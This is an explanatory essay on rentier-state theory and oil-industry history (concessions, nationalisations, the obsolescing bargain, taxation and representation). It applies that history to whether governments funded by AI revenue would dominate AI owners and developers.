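# Rentier states and AI: would officials who live on AI income dominate owners and developers?

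## What a rentier state is, and the three groups who might control AI wealth

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from sources such as oil sales to foreign buyers, rather than from taxing its own residents. Iraq is a textbook case. Daoud (2026), in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, puts oil at 97% of the country's exports and 90% of the government's income, although oil extraction employs only a small part of the workforce. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how such money affects politics, and in particular whether rulers who don't need their people's taxes stop listening to them. Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect AI to put other governments in a similar position, in which a few companies would earn enormous sums with few workers and the state would depend on those companies for revenue.

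Suppose three AI companies fund most of a government's spending, and income tax has dwindled because AI systems do much of the work that people used to do for wages. The finance minister wants a bigger share of the companies' profits, and the shareholders object. The president wants to use the models in a way that the engineers who run them refuse to support. Which of these groups can overrule the others?

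Officials who live on AI income might escape their citizens' control because they would no longer need the citizens' taxes. Whether they would also get their way with the people who own and build the AI is a separate question. For example, a government that depends on three companies for its budget may be able to ignore voters but still have to plead with those companies' chief executives.

### Rent

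Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep a resource, firm or worker in its present use. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to lift out of the ground and sells for 70, the owner of the well would go on pumping for anything over 10 dollars, so the other 60 are rent. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, explain that rent is so attractive to a finance ministry because a government can tax it at almost 100% without changing anyone's behaviour. In this example, the owner would still pump if the government took 59 of the 60 dollars.

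But the 10 dollars must cover every cost, including the cost of finding the oil. In an example from Boadway and Keen, a search costs 10 million dollars and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a deposit worth 160 million, which then costs nothing to extract. Nobody would search again if the government took the whole 160 million, even though it all looks like rent once the deposit is found. Refunding the 10 million and taking the other 150 would also end the searching, because nine searches in ten find nothing. The most the government can take from a successful search without deterring investors is 60 million. The investor then has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 90 million, which exactly balances the nine-in-ten chance of losing 10 million.

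Quasi-rent is income that exists only because somebody has already sunk money into a project, such as an oil well. Officials can seize it without reducing current output, but they lose future output because nobody drills the next well.

Much AI income is probably of this kind. Once a company has trained a model and filled a data centre with chips, it will keep them running as long as customers pay enough to cover electricity and upkeep. A large margin over those running costs may only repay the cost of training. Rents last only if rivals cannot copy the company's advantage or enter its market. Outside natural resources, Boadway and Keen trace lasting rents to protected intellectual property, superior management, better locations and barriers to competition. An AI company might have several of these advantages at once, but unlike an oil field, it might lose them to a cheaper competitor within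 a year.

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) treats three conditions as essential to a rentier state: the rent is external, meaning it comes from abroad; only a few people take part in producing it; and the government is its main recipient. Beblawi argued that rent residents pay each other is a transfer inside an economy that somebody has to keep productive. Foreign money can support a country with hardly any productive economy of its own.

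Beblawi conceded that how much external rent makes a rentier state is a matter of judgement. Dependence varies widely even among oil and gas producers. By Boadway and Keen's averages for 2000 to 2007, oil and gas supplied 97% of government revenue in Iraq, 83% in Oman, 72% in Saudi Arabia and 26% in Norway. Daoud also counts the income of sovereign wealth funds, the investment funds that states own, as external rent, since dividends on foreign shares come from abroad, require little domestic labour and go to the government. By Daoud's figures, taxes still raise less than 5% of GDP in the Gulf, against about 25% in advanced economies.

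AI fits the definition awkwardly. A country whose AI companies sold mainly to foreigners would collect external rent, much as Kuwait does. If the same companies sold mainly to businesses at home, the rent would be internal, and the country would not be a rentier state on Beblawi's terms. Beblawi drew the line there because internal rent needs a productive domestic economy behind it, which in 1987 meant productive people. That reason is much weaker where machines do the producing. For citizens, the important thing is whether the treasury's income depends on their work, and whether the rent comes from abroad is only a rough guide to that.

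### Taxing an asset and owning it

Government take is the share of a project's profit that the state receives through royalties, taxes and ownership. The barrel in the earlier example made a profit of 60 dollars. If the state charges a royalty of 10 dollars a barrel, a fee on production that the company owes whether or not it makes money, 50 dollars remain. A 40% profit tax brings the state another 20 dollars, leaving 30. If the state also owns a third of the company's shares, it receives 10 of those 30 dollars as dividends. In total, it collects 40 of the 60 dollars, a government take of two thirds.

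For a real project, the calculation has to cover the whole life of the field. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024), divides the present value of everything the government receives by the present value of the project's cash flow before tax. Present value gives less weight to money due in later years. The result doesn't show how the government collected the money, and the method can make surprisingly little difference. If a state buys 40% of a project and pays 40% of every cost as it falls due, it receives 40% of the net cash flow. A 40% tax on pure rent would bring in the same amount if the treasury refunded the same share of any losses. Benninger and colleagues therefore treat a paid-up state shareholding as similar to a rent tax.

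The theory of the firm best explains why officials would bother to own anything. No contract can cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), the published version of a Nobel lecture, defines an asset's owner as whoever has residual control, the power to decide how the asset is used when the contract doesn't specify it.

Hart gives the example of a power plant located next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter a great deal to the plant, but the contract does not mention it. The mine may supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and demand a high price for switching, since the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant had bought the mine, it could order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who disobeyed.

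A government that only taxes an AI company is in the position of Hart's power plant before it buys the coal mine. It may take most of the profit and still have no say over which model the company trains next or whom the company serves. A government that owns shares in the company can decide these things if it has enough votes. A tenth of the shares brings dividends and a seat at the annual meeting, but not control. Unlike the power plant, officials can also use the law, for example to forbid high-ash coal. But statutes have gaps, as contracts do, and until the legislature closes a gap, whoever has residual control of the company decides what it does in the cases the law doesn't cover.

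### Officials, capital owners and developers

Three groups might control AI wealth. Officials are the people who exercise state power, from a president to a tax inspector. Capital owners hold shares in AI companies and their data centres, or lend to them. Developers are the companies that build AI models, and their managers and engineers. Individuals can belong to more than one group. Engineers often own shares, and officials become capital owners when their state's sovereign wealth fund invests in AI.

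People who talk about "the AI companies" treat the last two groups as one, and the two often do share interests, especially over taxes. But investors cannot simply command the people they finance. Hart describes a project that costs 100 dollars, will yield 120, and is worth nothing without its manager. Halfway through, the manager threatens to leave. If the two sides bargain as equals, they split the 120, so the investor gets back only 60 of the 100 dollars invested. An investor who foresees this won't fund the project. Investors are safer when the project owns property that somebody else could run. A data centre full of chips would still be worth something to a rival firm if every engineer left, so investors in data centres are better protected than investors in a small research team.

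Contracts in the technology industry show the same struggle for control. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of how venture capitalists divide control with the founders of start-ups. Investors often gain full control if the company does badly, but they give up most of their control rights if it does very well. If AI companies follow that pattern, shareholders would find it hardest to discipline the founders of hugely successful ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company that builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The company's chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or just begin to ignore them. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to ask about developers separately.

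Officials can also be divided into rulers, who hold supreme office, and everyone below them, who has some power to obstruct orders. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this power has been one of the main checks on rulers, because they needed soldiers who could refuse an order and civil servants who could delay one. AI agents that reliably obeyed would remove the need for both. If the essay is right, a government could end up more powerful than investors and engineers while most of its employees, such as tax inspectors whose work is done by AI, lost whatever influence they had.

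The question of who would prevail has come up mainly in the debate on gradual disempowerment, the claim that people will lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that a state that lives on taxes from AI capital loses its incentive to look after citizens, as rentier states have. (The paper adds that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.) The related "intelligence curse" argument extends the worry from states to firms. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a sceptical blog post, notes that the disempowerment claim ends with humans losing power altogether, rather than with a few rich people owning all the AI. If officials kept control of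 both the money and the machines, the outcome would instead be rule by a few humans, an old and different problem that could still be dreadful for everyone else.

### What it would mean to dominate

"Dominate" here covers three abilities: to decide how the income is split, to replace the people who run the asset, and to survive the other side's refusal to cooperate. A group may have one of these abilities without the others.

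The split of income between the government and shareholders is the most visible. Officials set it if they can raise the government take from 40% to 60% over the shareholders' objections and actually collect it. If shareholders can get the increase withdrawn by threatening to build elsewhere, they set the split. A high take alone is weak evidence that officials are in control of the split, since investors may have agreed to it in return for something they wanted more, such as cheap electricity or protection from competitors.

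The power to replace someone depends on residual control. Shareholders with enough votes can dismiss a chief executive. A government can do the same if it owns the company or if the law lets it appoint its own managers. Developers have a similar power when they can replace one investor with another on the same terms.

Refusal is the hardest to judge in advance. Hart points out that buying the coal mine would be worth little to the power plant if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for digging the cleaner coal. Similarly, a government might own every share in an AI company and still have to give the company's engineers whatever they asked for. But officials can also withhold the electricity, building permits and court enforcement of contracts that even a company with irreplaceable engineers needs.

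It also matters how quickly a refusal does damage. If investors stop lending, the existing data centres keep running until their chips grow old. If the engineers walk out, the damage could come within weeks, depending on how much of their work the AI systems had already taken over. An official who can manage without new investment for three years may not need to manage for ten, if an election or a rival's collapse comes first.

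Beblawi thought that the same people would, before long, control both the external rent and the state. Either the few who held the rent would use their economic power to seize political power, or the political elite would take the rent from them.

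## How oil governments took the rents from foreign companies, 1901 to 1980

Beblawi's prediction came true in most big oil exporters because governments slowly took the rent from foreign companies. The companies kept most of the profit for the first half of the twentieth century and mostly held on to the oilfields until the 1970s. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, estimates that state-owned companies controlled between 73% and 95% of the world's oil reserves by 2012, depending on how one counts fields where private firms still do some of the work.

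### What a concession gave each side

A concession gave one company the sole right to look for oil across a large territory, and to produce and sell what it found, commonly for sixty years. William Knox D'Arcy, an English-born investor, obtained the first important concession in the Middle East from the shah of Persia in 1901. The shah's government received 20,000 pounds in cash, another 20,000 in shares and a promise of 16% of annual profits. D'Arcy's backers had almost given up when the drillers struck oil in 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later Anglo-Iranian and now BP, took over the concession the next year, and the British government bought 51% of the company in 1914. In 1933 King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia made a similar deal with Standard Oil of California, which agreed to pay 35,000 pounds in gold at the start and a royalty of four gold shillings per ton.

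The rulers had given up residual control along with the oil. The companies decided how much to pump, and the rulers could not order them to pump more, although royalties rose with every ton. The Saudi king could still press for more. The president of Texaco, which became a partner in the Saudi venture, Aramco, later told American investigators that output had to rise substantially to keep the king satisfied.

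A ruler who disliked the terms had few other companies to turn to. In 1952 staff at the FTC, the American competition authority, reported that seven companies controlled most of the oil, refining, transport and marketing outside the United States through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries. The partners in the Iraq Petroleum Company, which had nearly all of Iraq's oil to itself from 1925 to 1961, also held concessions in neighbouring countries, so they could pump less in a country whose government disputed the terms and more next door. Most crude went from a company's own wells to its own refineries, so there was hardly an open market. The companies set the price themselves and published it as a "posted price", which became the basis for the governments' taxes.

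Mahdavi cites production costs of $0.23 a barrel in Saudi Arabia, $0.50 in Venezuela and $1.01 in the United States. At any price that covered American costs, most of the revenue from a Saudi barrel was rent.

### From 16% of the profit to the whole company

Mexico made the first big seizure outside the Soviet Union in March 1938, when President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the American and British oil companies after they refused a wage award that the courts had upheld. The state now had a claim to all the profit, but the companies organised a boycott that shut Mexican oil out of many export markets. In Bauerle Danzman's *Book Review Roundtable* on the politics of nationalisation, Paul Musgrave argues that foreign reactions reduced Mexico's gains and for a while discouraged other governments from following, even though the US government's response was fairly mild.

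Venezuela's government took a large share of oil profits without seizing the companies' assets. A 1943 law raised royalties and taxes to a level that officials expected to bring in about half the industry's profit, and gave the companies new forty-year concessions in return. In 1948 the legislature established the fifty-fifty rule by adding a further tax on any company whose profit still exceeded the state's share. Venezuelan officials went to the Middle East the following year to publicise the rule. Higher taxes there would benefit Venezuela by making rival oil more expensive.

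King Ibn Saud's officials were already asking Aramco for more. According to company testimony that Mahdavi quotes, they asked whether the income tax Aramco paid in the United States could go to them instead. This was largely possible because American law let companies subtract foreign income tax from their tax bill at home. When Aramco agreed on 30 December 1950 to a Saudi income tax that would split the profit equally, much of the cost fell on the US Treasury, so Aramco's owners had less reason to fight the tax.

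In Iran the split was worse for the government, and the company, Anglo-Iranian, was less flexible. A 1949 agreement would have raised the government's royalty modestly. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that it came to seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela received about thirty. Parliament rejected the agreement, and the British refused a fifty-fifty split. In March 1951 an assassin killed the prime minister, Ali Razmara, who had just spoken against nationalisation. Within thirteen days parliament passed Mohammad Mossadegh's bill to nationalise Anglo-Iranian.

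Mahdavi compares Iran and Saudi Arabia to show that a sense of unfairness drives nationalisation. From 1943 to 1951, Iran received on average 27% of the oil revenue it shared with Britain, and Saudi Arabia received 62% of what it shared with the United States. The contrast is real, but the percentages compare the host government's receipts with those of a foreign government, a company or both, depending on the data, so they do not measure government take. The Saudis bargained for half of the profit in 1950, which they would hardly have done if they had already been getting 62%.

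Britain sent warships to the Gulf and enforced an embargo on Iranian oil, and the big companies made up the shortfall with oil from Iran's neighbours. In August 1953 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, organised a coup that removed Mossadegh. Under a new agreement in 1954, a consortium of Western companies ran the fields and shared the profit equally with Iran.

The fifty-fifty profit split then remained standard for most of two decades, and governments and companies argued instead over the posted price, which was used to calculate taxable profit. If a company cut that price by ten cents, a government taxing half the profit lost five cents on every barrel. After the companies cut the posted price in August 1960 without consulting anyone, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which achieved little at first.

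Libya broke the pattern in 1970, when Muammar Qaddafi's government ordered production cuts at Occidental, an American independent that depended on Libyan crude. Occidental gave in to a higher posted price and a higher tax, and the other companies in Libya soon followed, accepting tax rates of at least 55%. Gulf governments wanted the same terms. In February 1971, after OPEC had threatened to embargo any company that held out, 22 companies signed an agreement in Tehran that conceded a 55% tax rate and a higher posted price. A separate agreement in Tripoli in April gave Libya still more per barrel. Both agreements were meant to last five years, but in October 1973 the Gulf governments stopped negotiating and raised the posted price by 70% themselves.

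By then several governments had gone beyond taxes. Algeria took 51% of the French companies' oil operations in February 1971. Libya seized BP's share of a large field that December and majority stakes in other companies in 1973. Iraq took back the unexploited parts of the Iraq Petroleum Company's concession in 1961 and nationalised the company in June 1972.

Saudi Arabia instead bought Aramco in steps, taking 25% in 1973, raising its share to 60% in 1974 and buying the rest by 1980. Even at the 1971 tax rate of 55%, a government with 60% of the shares would take $55 of every $100 in profit as tax and $27 of the remaining $45 as owner, a total government take of 82%. The tax rate soon rose further. The purchase price was based on the book value of the wells and equipment and included nothing for the oil still in the ground.

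### The obsolescing bargain

The standard explanation of why the owners lost comes from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his idea that the first deal favours the company, but power then moves to the host government as the company's assets become hostages.

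At first, the government can offer only the right to search for oil that may not exist. Most searches fail, and the company can drill in another country, so it will come only for generous terms. Suppose it spends 100 million dollars on wells and a pipeline and finds a large field. The risk that justified the terms is now gone, and the old contract looks like a giveaway to a new minister. The company cannot move the pipeline, so nearly all the return on its 100 million has become quasi-rent, which the government can demand.

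What restrains the government at this point is its need for the company's next investment, its engineers and its customers. All of these matter less as the field matures and officials learn the business. So the government asks for more, the company agrees because some profit is better than none, and a few years later the government asks again. The contract goes out of date even if both sides signed it in good faith. (A data centre is a sunk investment too, though its chips wear out or fall behind much sooner than a pipeline.)

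In Saudi Arabia, Aramco's foreign owners were close to literal hostages, because the king could take their property and used that threat to get political work from them. In May 1973 King Faisal threatened to nationalise Aramco if American policy towards Israel did not change. *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (JTA, 1974) reports a Senate subcommittee's finding that the four American owners then spent six months campaigning in the United States to weaken support for Israel.

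Companies that expect a government to take their rents try to protect themselves. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, point out that the threat gives a company reason to influence the host country's politics by whatever means it has. Another defence is a treaty that bars the government from changing agreed terms. In their model, a few poor countries that sign such treaties can push all the others into signing, which leaves them all worse off.

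### What Vernon's explanation leaves out

Sunk costs cannot explain when governments won. Anglo-Iranian had a vast refinery and decades of investment in Iran in 1951, but the government lost its dispute with the company. Twenty years later, governments won almost everywhere against companies with similar investments at risk.

The companies were vulnerable partly because, in nearly every exporting country, the state owned the oil in the ground and a concession was a lease. Rutledge (2017), in *Oil rent, the Rentier State/Resource Curse Narrative and the GCC Countries*, describes such states as landlords whose legitimate role is to get the highest rent they can for national property. The description is partisan, and OPEC's own journal published the article, but it fits the law. A government that ended a concession was taking back its own oil, even if it owed the company compensation for the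 pipes. The United Nations General Assembly declared permanent sovereignty over natural resources in 1962, before most of the takeovers, and reaffirmed it in 1974.

Governments also gained other buyers. In 1951 the seven companies could keep almost all Iranian oil off the market because they owned most of the tankers and refineries needed to ship and process it. By 1970 dozens of independents were competing for crude, demand was close to production capacity, and a company like Occidental could not make up for oil lost in a dispute by pumping more elsewhere.

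Military enforcement also declined. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, find that American, British and French military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year before 1967 to one a year afterwards. Expropriations in all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

Their model gives a condition under which a government will leave a company alone:

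δV ≥ (1 − e)(r − T)

Here r is the company's revenue this year and T is the tax it has agreed to pay, so r − T is what the government could seize. The chance that courts or foreign troops would reverse the seizure is e. V is the value, from next year on, of the taxes the government would lose if the company left, and δ discounts it to the present. Suppose r − T is 100 million dollars. With an 80% chance of reversal, a seizure is worth 20 million on average, so future taxes worth 20 million today are enough to prevent it. Once neither courts nor foreign troops would reverse a seizure, e is zero and the company has to offer future taxes worth 100 million. It does so by investing slowly and paying more tax later.

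Paltseva and her co-authors test this on 7,450 oil and gas fields operated by 144 companies. They compare fields before and after the break, in countries with weak and strong limits on the executive, and under companies from the three military powers and from other rich countries. Where those limits were weak, American, British and French companies began to delay production by two to four years, until they resembled companies whose home governments had never sent troops. The governments' share of the rent rose by about 20 percentage points, which more than made up for the cost of the delays. A general rise in oil prices would not easily explain this pattern, since it would have helped governments against every company. But companies from the three powers also held many of the oldest and most one-sided concessions, so decolonisation may account for some of the shift.

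Lastly, governments needed people who could run the fields. Mexican oil workers kept their industry going after 1938, with difficulty. Aramco had trained Saudis for decades by the time the government bought it, and buying it in stages kept its foreign managers and customers in place while the company promoted more Saudis. It is hard to measure how much local expertise mattered elsewhere. In the same roundtable, John Duffield criticizes Mahdavi for accepting the shah's assurances that Iranians could run the industry in the 1970s, when the shah may have been bluffing.

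### When governments nationalise, and what rulers gain

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) ask why a government that can raise taxes would take over a company that produces oil more cheaply than its own officials could. In principle, a contract could let the tax rise with the oil price and still leave the company a reason to invest. But as they explain in a summary for VoxEU, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The company is protected only by the government's interest in efficient future production and by whatever checks stop the current rulers from ignoring the future.

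An example with invented numbers shows how a boom can make seizure profitable for a government. In a normal year, a foreign company makes a profit of 100 million dollars and pays half in tax. If a state company took over the wells, it would make 80 million in the first year, so the treasury would gain 30 million. Poor management would then cost the treasury 5 million a year forever, a loss worth 50 million today at a 10% discount rate. The government would therefore lose by seizing the wells. If a high oil price triples profits for one year, the government would get 150 million in tax or 240 million by seizing the wells. The gain of 90 million would exceed the same 50 million loss.

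Guriev and his colleagues tested the prediction on expropriations of foreign oil companies around the world, first using 73 cases from 1960 to 2002 and then, in the published version, data to 2006. Nationalisation was more likely when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when political institutions were weak. Both results held when they compared each country only with itself over time, so the results don't just reflect some countries being more prone to expropriate. Some doubt remains about the effect of price, because most of the cases fall in the 1970s, when governments were also watching each other succeed and the Western powers had stopped intervening. Causation also ran the other way, since governments used the control over output they gained from takeovers to push prices up.

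Mahdavi's 2014 article supports the idea that success spreads, since nationalisations in one year made others more likely in the next. The article covers 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counts a nationalisation when a state founds a majority-owned oil company. A typical country's estimated chance of nationalising in a given year rose from about 1% to 4% when the oil price went from average to extremely high, and from 1% to nearly 5% when the country joined OPEC. It fell from 3% to under 1% as a country went from full autocracy to full democracy. These chances are small, as one would expect for something most countries do once.

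*Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi's later book, examines rulers' motives using data for 187 countries over 116 years. It distinguishes governments that own an oil company on paper while foreigners run the wells from governments that run the wells themselves. In Hart's terms, only the second kind of takeover gives officials residual control. Mahdavi argues that insecure rulers are the most likely to take over the running of the wells. They learn that another government has a better deal, need money quickly to buy off or crush rivals, and care little that production will suffer in ten years. A secure ruler can leave the wells to the company and collect more money over time.

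The statistical results indicate that governments that took over operations captured more of the revenue, and that their leaders and regimes were more likely to survive. The money the owners lost helped officials stay in office, so the results bear on whether officials escape their citizens' control as well as on whether they beat the companies.

The claim about insecure rulers is shakier. Bauerle Danzman suggests that the companies' choices may explain the pattern. A company concedes higher royalties to a secure ruler because it will have to deal with that person for years, but it holds out against a weak one, who then seizes the wells because no better contract is available. Duffield objects that the statistics measure insecurity mainly by the age of the regime. Iraq's governments changed repeatedly in the 1960s, but the comparatively stable Baathist regime was the one that nationalised.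 If steadier regimes are the ones that dare to nationalise, some of their longevity would have come even without a nationalised oil company.

### Where the owners won

The oil companies defeated Iran in 1953 with the backing of the American and British governments, the second of which owned 51% of Anglo-Iranian. Anglo-Iranian's private shareholders gained little. The company had held the whole concession before nationalisation, and it came back with 40% of the consortium. American companies received another 40%, and Shell and a French company divided the rest. Iran got the equal split of profits that the British had earlier refused it. Anglo-Iranian would probably have done better to concede that split in 1949, as Aramco did the following year.

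The companies beat Iran's government again in the 1970s, this time without a coup. In 1973 the shah took over operations from the consortium, and revenue rose at first. But the companies still controlled the routes to foreign customers, and *Power Grab* describes how they retaliated in 1976 by stripping the national oil company of its ability to sell on the world market. The shah could set output and prices, but he struggled to sell the oil, and the unstable income contributed to the fall of the monarchy in 1979. Iraq's government had taken the same risk in 1972 and succeeded. Duffield thinks Mahdavi's theory cannot explain this difference.

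In the United States, oil outside public land usually belonged to whoever owned the ground above it. Companies leased it from many private landowners in return for a royalty, so the government had no concession to cancel. Mahdavi's model estimates a 10% chance of an American nationalisation in 1974, but it never happened. Strong courts and an elected legislature alone might explain that. Norway also had both, but its state owned the oil under its seabed and could take most of the profit through taxes and a state company without expropriating anyone.

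American owners were also citizens of the country that taxed them, with votes and friends in Congress, unlike the foreign shareholders of Aramco or Anglo-Iranian. Until 1969 the tax code let oil producers deduct 27.5% of a well's gross income from their taxable income, however little the well had cost them. Congress then cut that allowance, and in 1975 withdrew it from the largest companies. The federal government also capped the price of domestic crude for most of the 1970s and put a special tax on the oil industry's windfall in 1980, but it let landowners and companies keep their oil and wells.

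## The theory that rents free a state from its citizens, 1970 to 2000

By the 1960s, oil money paid for much of what governments did in oil-exporting countries. In a 1970 essay, the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy examined how this income was affecting Iran and brought the term "rentier state" into the study of oil exporters.

### Mahdavy, Beblawi and Luciani

Mahdavy defined rentier states as countries that regularly received substantial external rent, mainly oil royalties but also Suez Canal tolls and pipeline fees. Mahdavy placed the change in the Middle East between 1950 and 1956, when governments there began to keep much more of this money.

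The oil industry bought little from the rest of Iran's economy and employed few Iranians, so the government's income could grow while farms and workshops stayed as they were. Officials could spend more without raising taxes, and could import whatever the country didn't make. Mahdavy thought this made them complacent. Falling behind economically causes alarm in a poor country without oil and sometimes brings down the government, but in Iran imported prosperity removed some of the urgency, and officials put their effort into preserving the existing order.

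This was mostly a complaint about economic development. The political theory came later, above all in *The Rentier State* (1987), which Beblawi edited with the Italian political economist Giacomo Luciani for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome. Abdulla points out in *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (1999) that Mahdavy concentrated on the state and said little about its ties to the economy, while Beblawi began with the economy. Arab oil states met all of Beblawi's conditions, and oil employed only 2 to 3% of their workers.

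Beblawi also thought that rent changes how people behave, because it breaks the link between work and reward. Gulf laws restricted most trades to citizens, so foreigners needed a citizen sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds for lending a name. During Kuwait's stock market boom, the government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, and citizens who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them, along with the citizenship certificate that proved it. The idea of a "rentier mentality" is the least convincing part of the theory. *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik 1999) offers a simpler explanation, that Saudi investors preferred trade to industry because they could not predict what princes would do and had no recourse if somebody stole their business proposals.

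Luciani classified states by how they were financed. A production state relies on taxes from its own economy. An allocation state gets more than 40% of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources, and its spending makes up a large share of national income. Suppose the private economy in each grows from $100 billion to $110 billion. A production state that taxes all income at 25% gains $2.5 billion in revenue, while an allocation state that levies no taxes gains nothing. Its officials may still want growth, but their budget doesn't depend on it. In *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, Gray quotes Luciani's conclusion that such a state needs no economic policy: "all it needs is an expenditure policy".

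### From outside income to obedient citizens

The theory links oil money to political obedience through several steps, each of which can fail separately. First, foreign money goes straight to the treasury. A government with enough of this money has little reason to tax, since taxation requires inspectors and records and angers people.

Without taxes, officials have much less to bargain about with their citizens. A taxpayer can hide income, work less or refuse to pay, and a government may have to offer something to prevent this. Somebody who pays no tax and receives free schooling and a government job has no payment to withhold. Beblawi called the budget of an oil state a "one-sided document" because it listed promised spending with almost no taxes to pay for it, and he thought that citizens who paid nothing would demand much less say in politics. Scholars summarized the idea as "no representation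 without taxation", reversing the American revolutionaries' slogan.

Finally, spending buys loyalty. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait wanted leading families to have a stake in the new state, so the government bought their land for far more than its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the system. Most ordinary citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Luciani also argued that dissatisfied citizens don't organise because someone who wants a larger share will nearly always do better by finding a well-connected relative than by joining a movement to change how the state distributes its money. Oil money also pays for police to deal with those who join such a movement anyway.

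The theory's weakest step may be the claim that people who pay little tax demand little from the state. People can care how a government spends money they did not supply, particularly when they think the oil belongs to the nation. Okruhlik found that Saudis came to see free services as a right of citizenship rather than a gift from the royal family. A threat to cut subsidies then provoked the same kind of opposition as a new tax.

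The theory also assumes that the state already has the rent. Beblawi noticed that Arab governments behaved differently when external income went to somebody else. In countries without much oil, such as Egypt, much foreign money came through workers in the Gulf, foreign banks and tourists. Governments there courted these people with tax exemptions and other incentives. Officials therefore became more deferential when rent was in private hands, at least towards the people who held it. AI profits also go to companies before any of the money reaches a treasury.

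### Parliaments in exchange for revenue

Luciani and Beblawi had reversed an older argument about Europe. Medieval and early modern kings needed their subjects' money for wars. Kings who could not simply take it called assemblies to ask for it, and the assemblies demanded a say over policy in return. If parliaments arose because kings needed taxes, a king with enough oil income would not have needed to call one.

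Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that when a king needs revenue, whose wishes he follows depends on how easily taxpayers can move their assets. A government that wants money from people with mobile assets may have to adopt policies those people like.

Suppose a king needs 110 coins for an army and has two subjects to tax. A landowner earns 100 coins from an estate. The estate can't leave the kingdom, so the king can take 80 coins. A merchant also earns 100, but can trade from another port and will not pay more than 40. The landowner wants the army to defend the border, and the merchant wants it to protect the shipping routes. If the king defends the border, the merchant moves half the business abroad and pays only 20 coins. The king then has only 100, too few for the army. If the king protects shipping, the merchant stays and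 pays 40, the landowner still pays 80, and the king has 120. So the king protects shipping, although the landowner pays twice as much tax as the merchant.

If a foreign mining company now pays the king 50 coins a year, he can afford the army whether or not he protects the shipping routes. Protecting them would still bring in 20 extra coins, but he no longer needs the money and can ignore the merchant.

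Bates and Lien thought this explained both the origins of political democracy and its limits, since influence goes only to the taxpayers who can take their business elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to foreign companies. An oil company that has not yet drilled can still go elsewhere, as the merchant can, but once it has laid a pipeline it is tied to the country like the landowner, which is Vernon's obsolescing bargain again.

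The historical evidence that kings granted parliaments in exchange for taxes is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that England developed an effective parliament because its kings were strong. From the eleventh century, a noble who failed to appear at the king's court marked himself as a rebel. In the thirteenth century, kings ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit them, so that the communities could not later reject what their representatives had accepted. Representation was a duty before it became a right, and the communities had to pay heavily for it. No comparable national system developed in France, where local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes.

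Boucoyannis argues that the decisive taxpayers were the nobles, not the merchants. Because English kings could tax the nobles, the nobles had a reason to keep attending the assembly that discussed taxes, and they were powerful enough to limit the king later. Bargaining became important only once the assembly existed. Rentier theory can still fit this account, because a ruler with oil can leave the most powerful families untaxed, which gives them little reason to build or defend a parliament. But the account weakens the hope that a government short of money will have to offer representation, since a government that can't collect taxes effectively may end up with neither the revenue nor a parliament.

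### Two models of rulers with untaxed money

After 2000, economists and political scientists modeled parts of the argument mathematically. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith describe a ruler who stays in office with the support of a coalition of W people. The ruler chooses them from a larger pool of S people, such as the members of the only legal party.

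In a simplified version, each supporter receives z a year. A rival who wants to take over can promise the whole year's revenue, R, to the W people who help, which comes to R/W each. But after the takeover the rival can choose new supporters, so each helper has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition. If all future years together count F times as much as this year, a supporter stays loyal when

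z × [1 + F × (1 − W/S)] ≥ R/W

Suppose revenue is a billion dollars, the coalition has 1,000 people, the pool has a million, and F is 9. The rival can offer each helper a one-time payment of a million dollars. A helper who accepts will almost certainly be out of the coalition the next year, so the ruler can keep a supporter loyal with about 100,000 dollars a year. The ruler therefore spends 100 million on the coalition and has 900 million left for anything else.

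Whether the billion comes from taxes or oil only matters when people outside the coalition might revolt. The ruler can try to satisfy them with better public services, or can make it harder for them to organise by closing newspapers and universities and banning meetings. Such repression also damages the economy. If it halves private output, a ruler who raises the whole billion from taxes loses 500 million, while one who gets 900 million from oil and 100 million from taxes loses 50 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect rulers with income that doesn't come from taxes to repress where others would make concessions.

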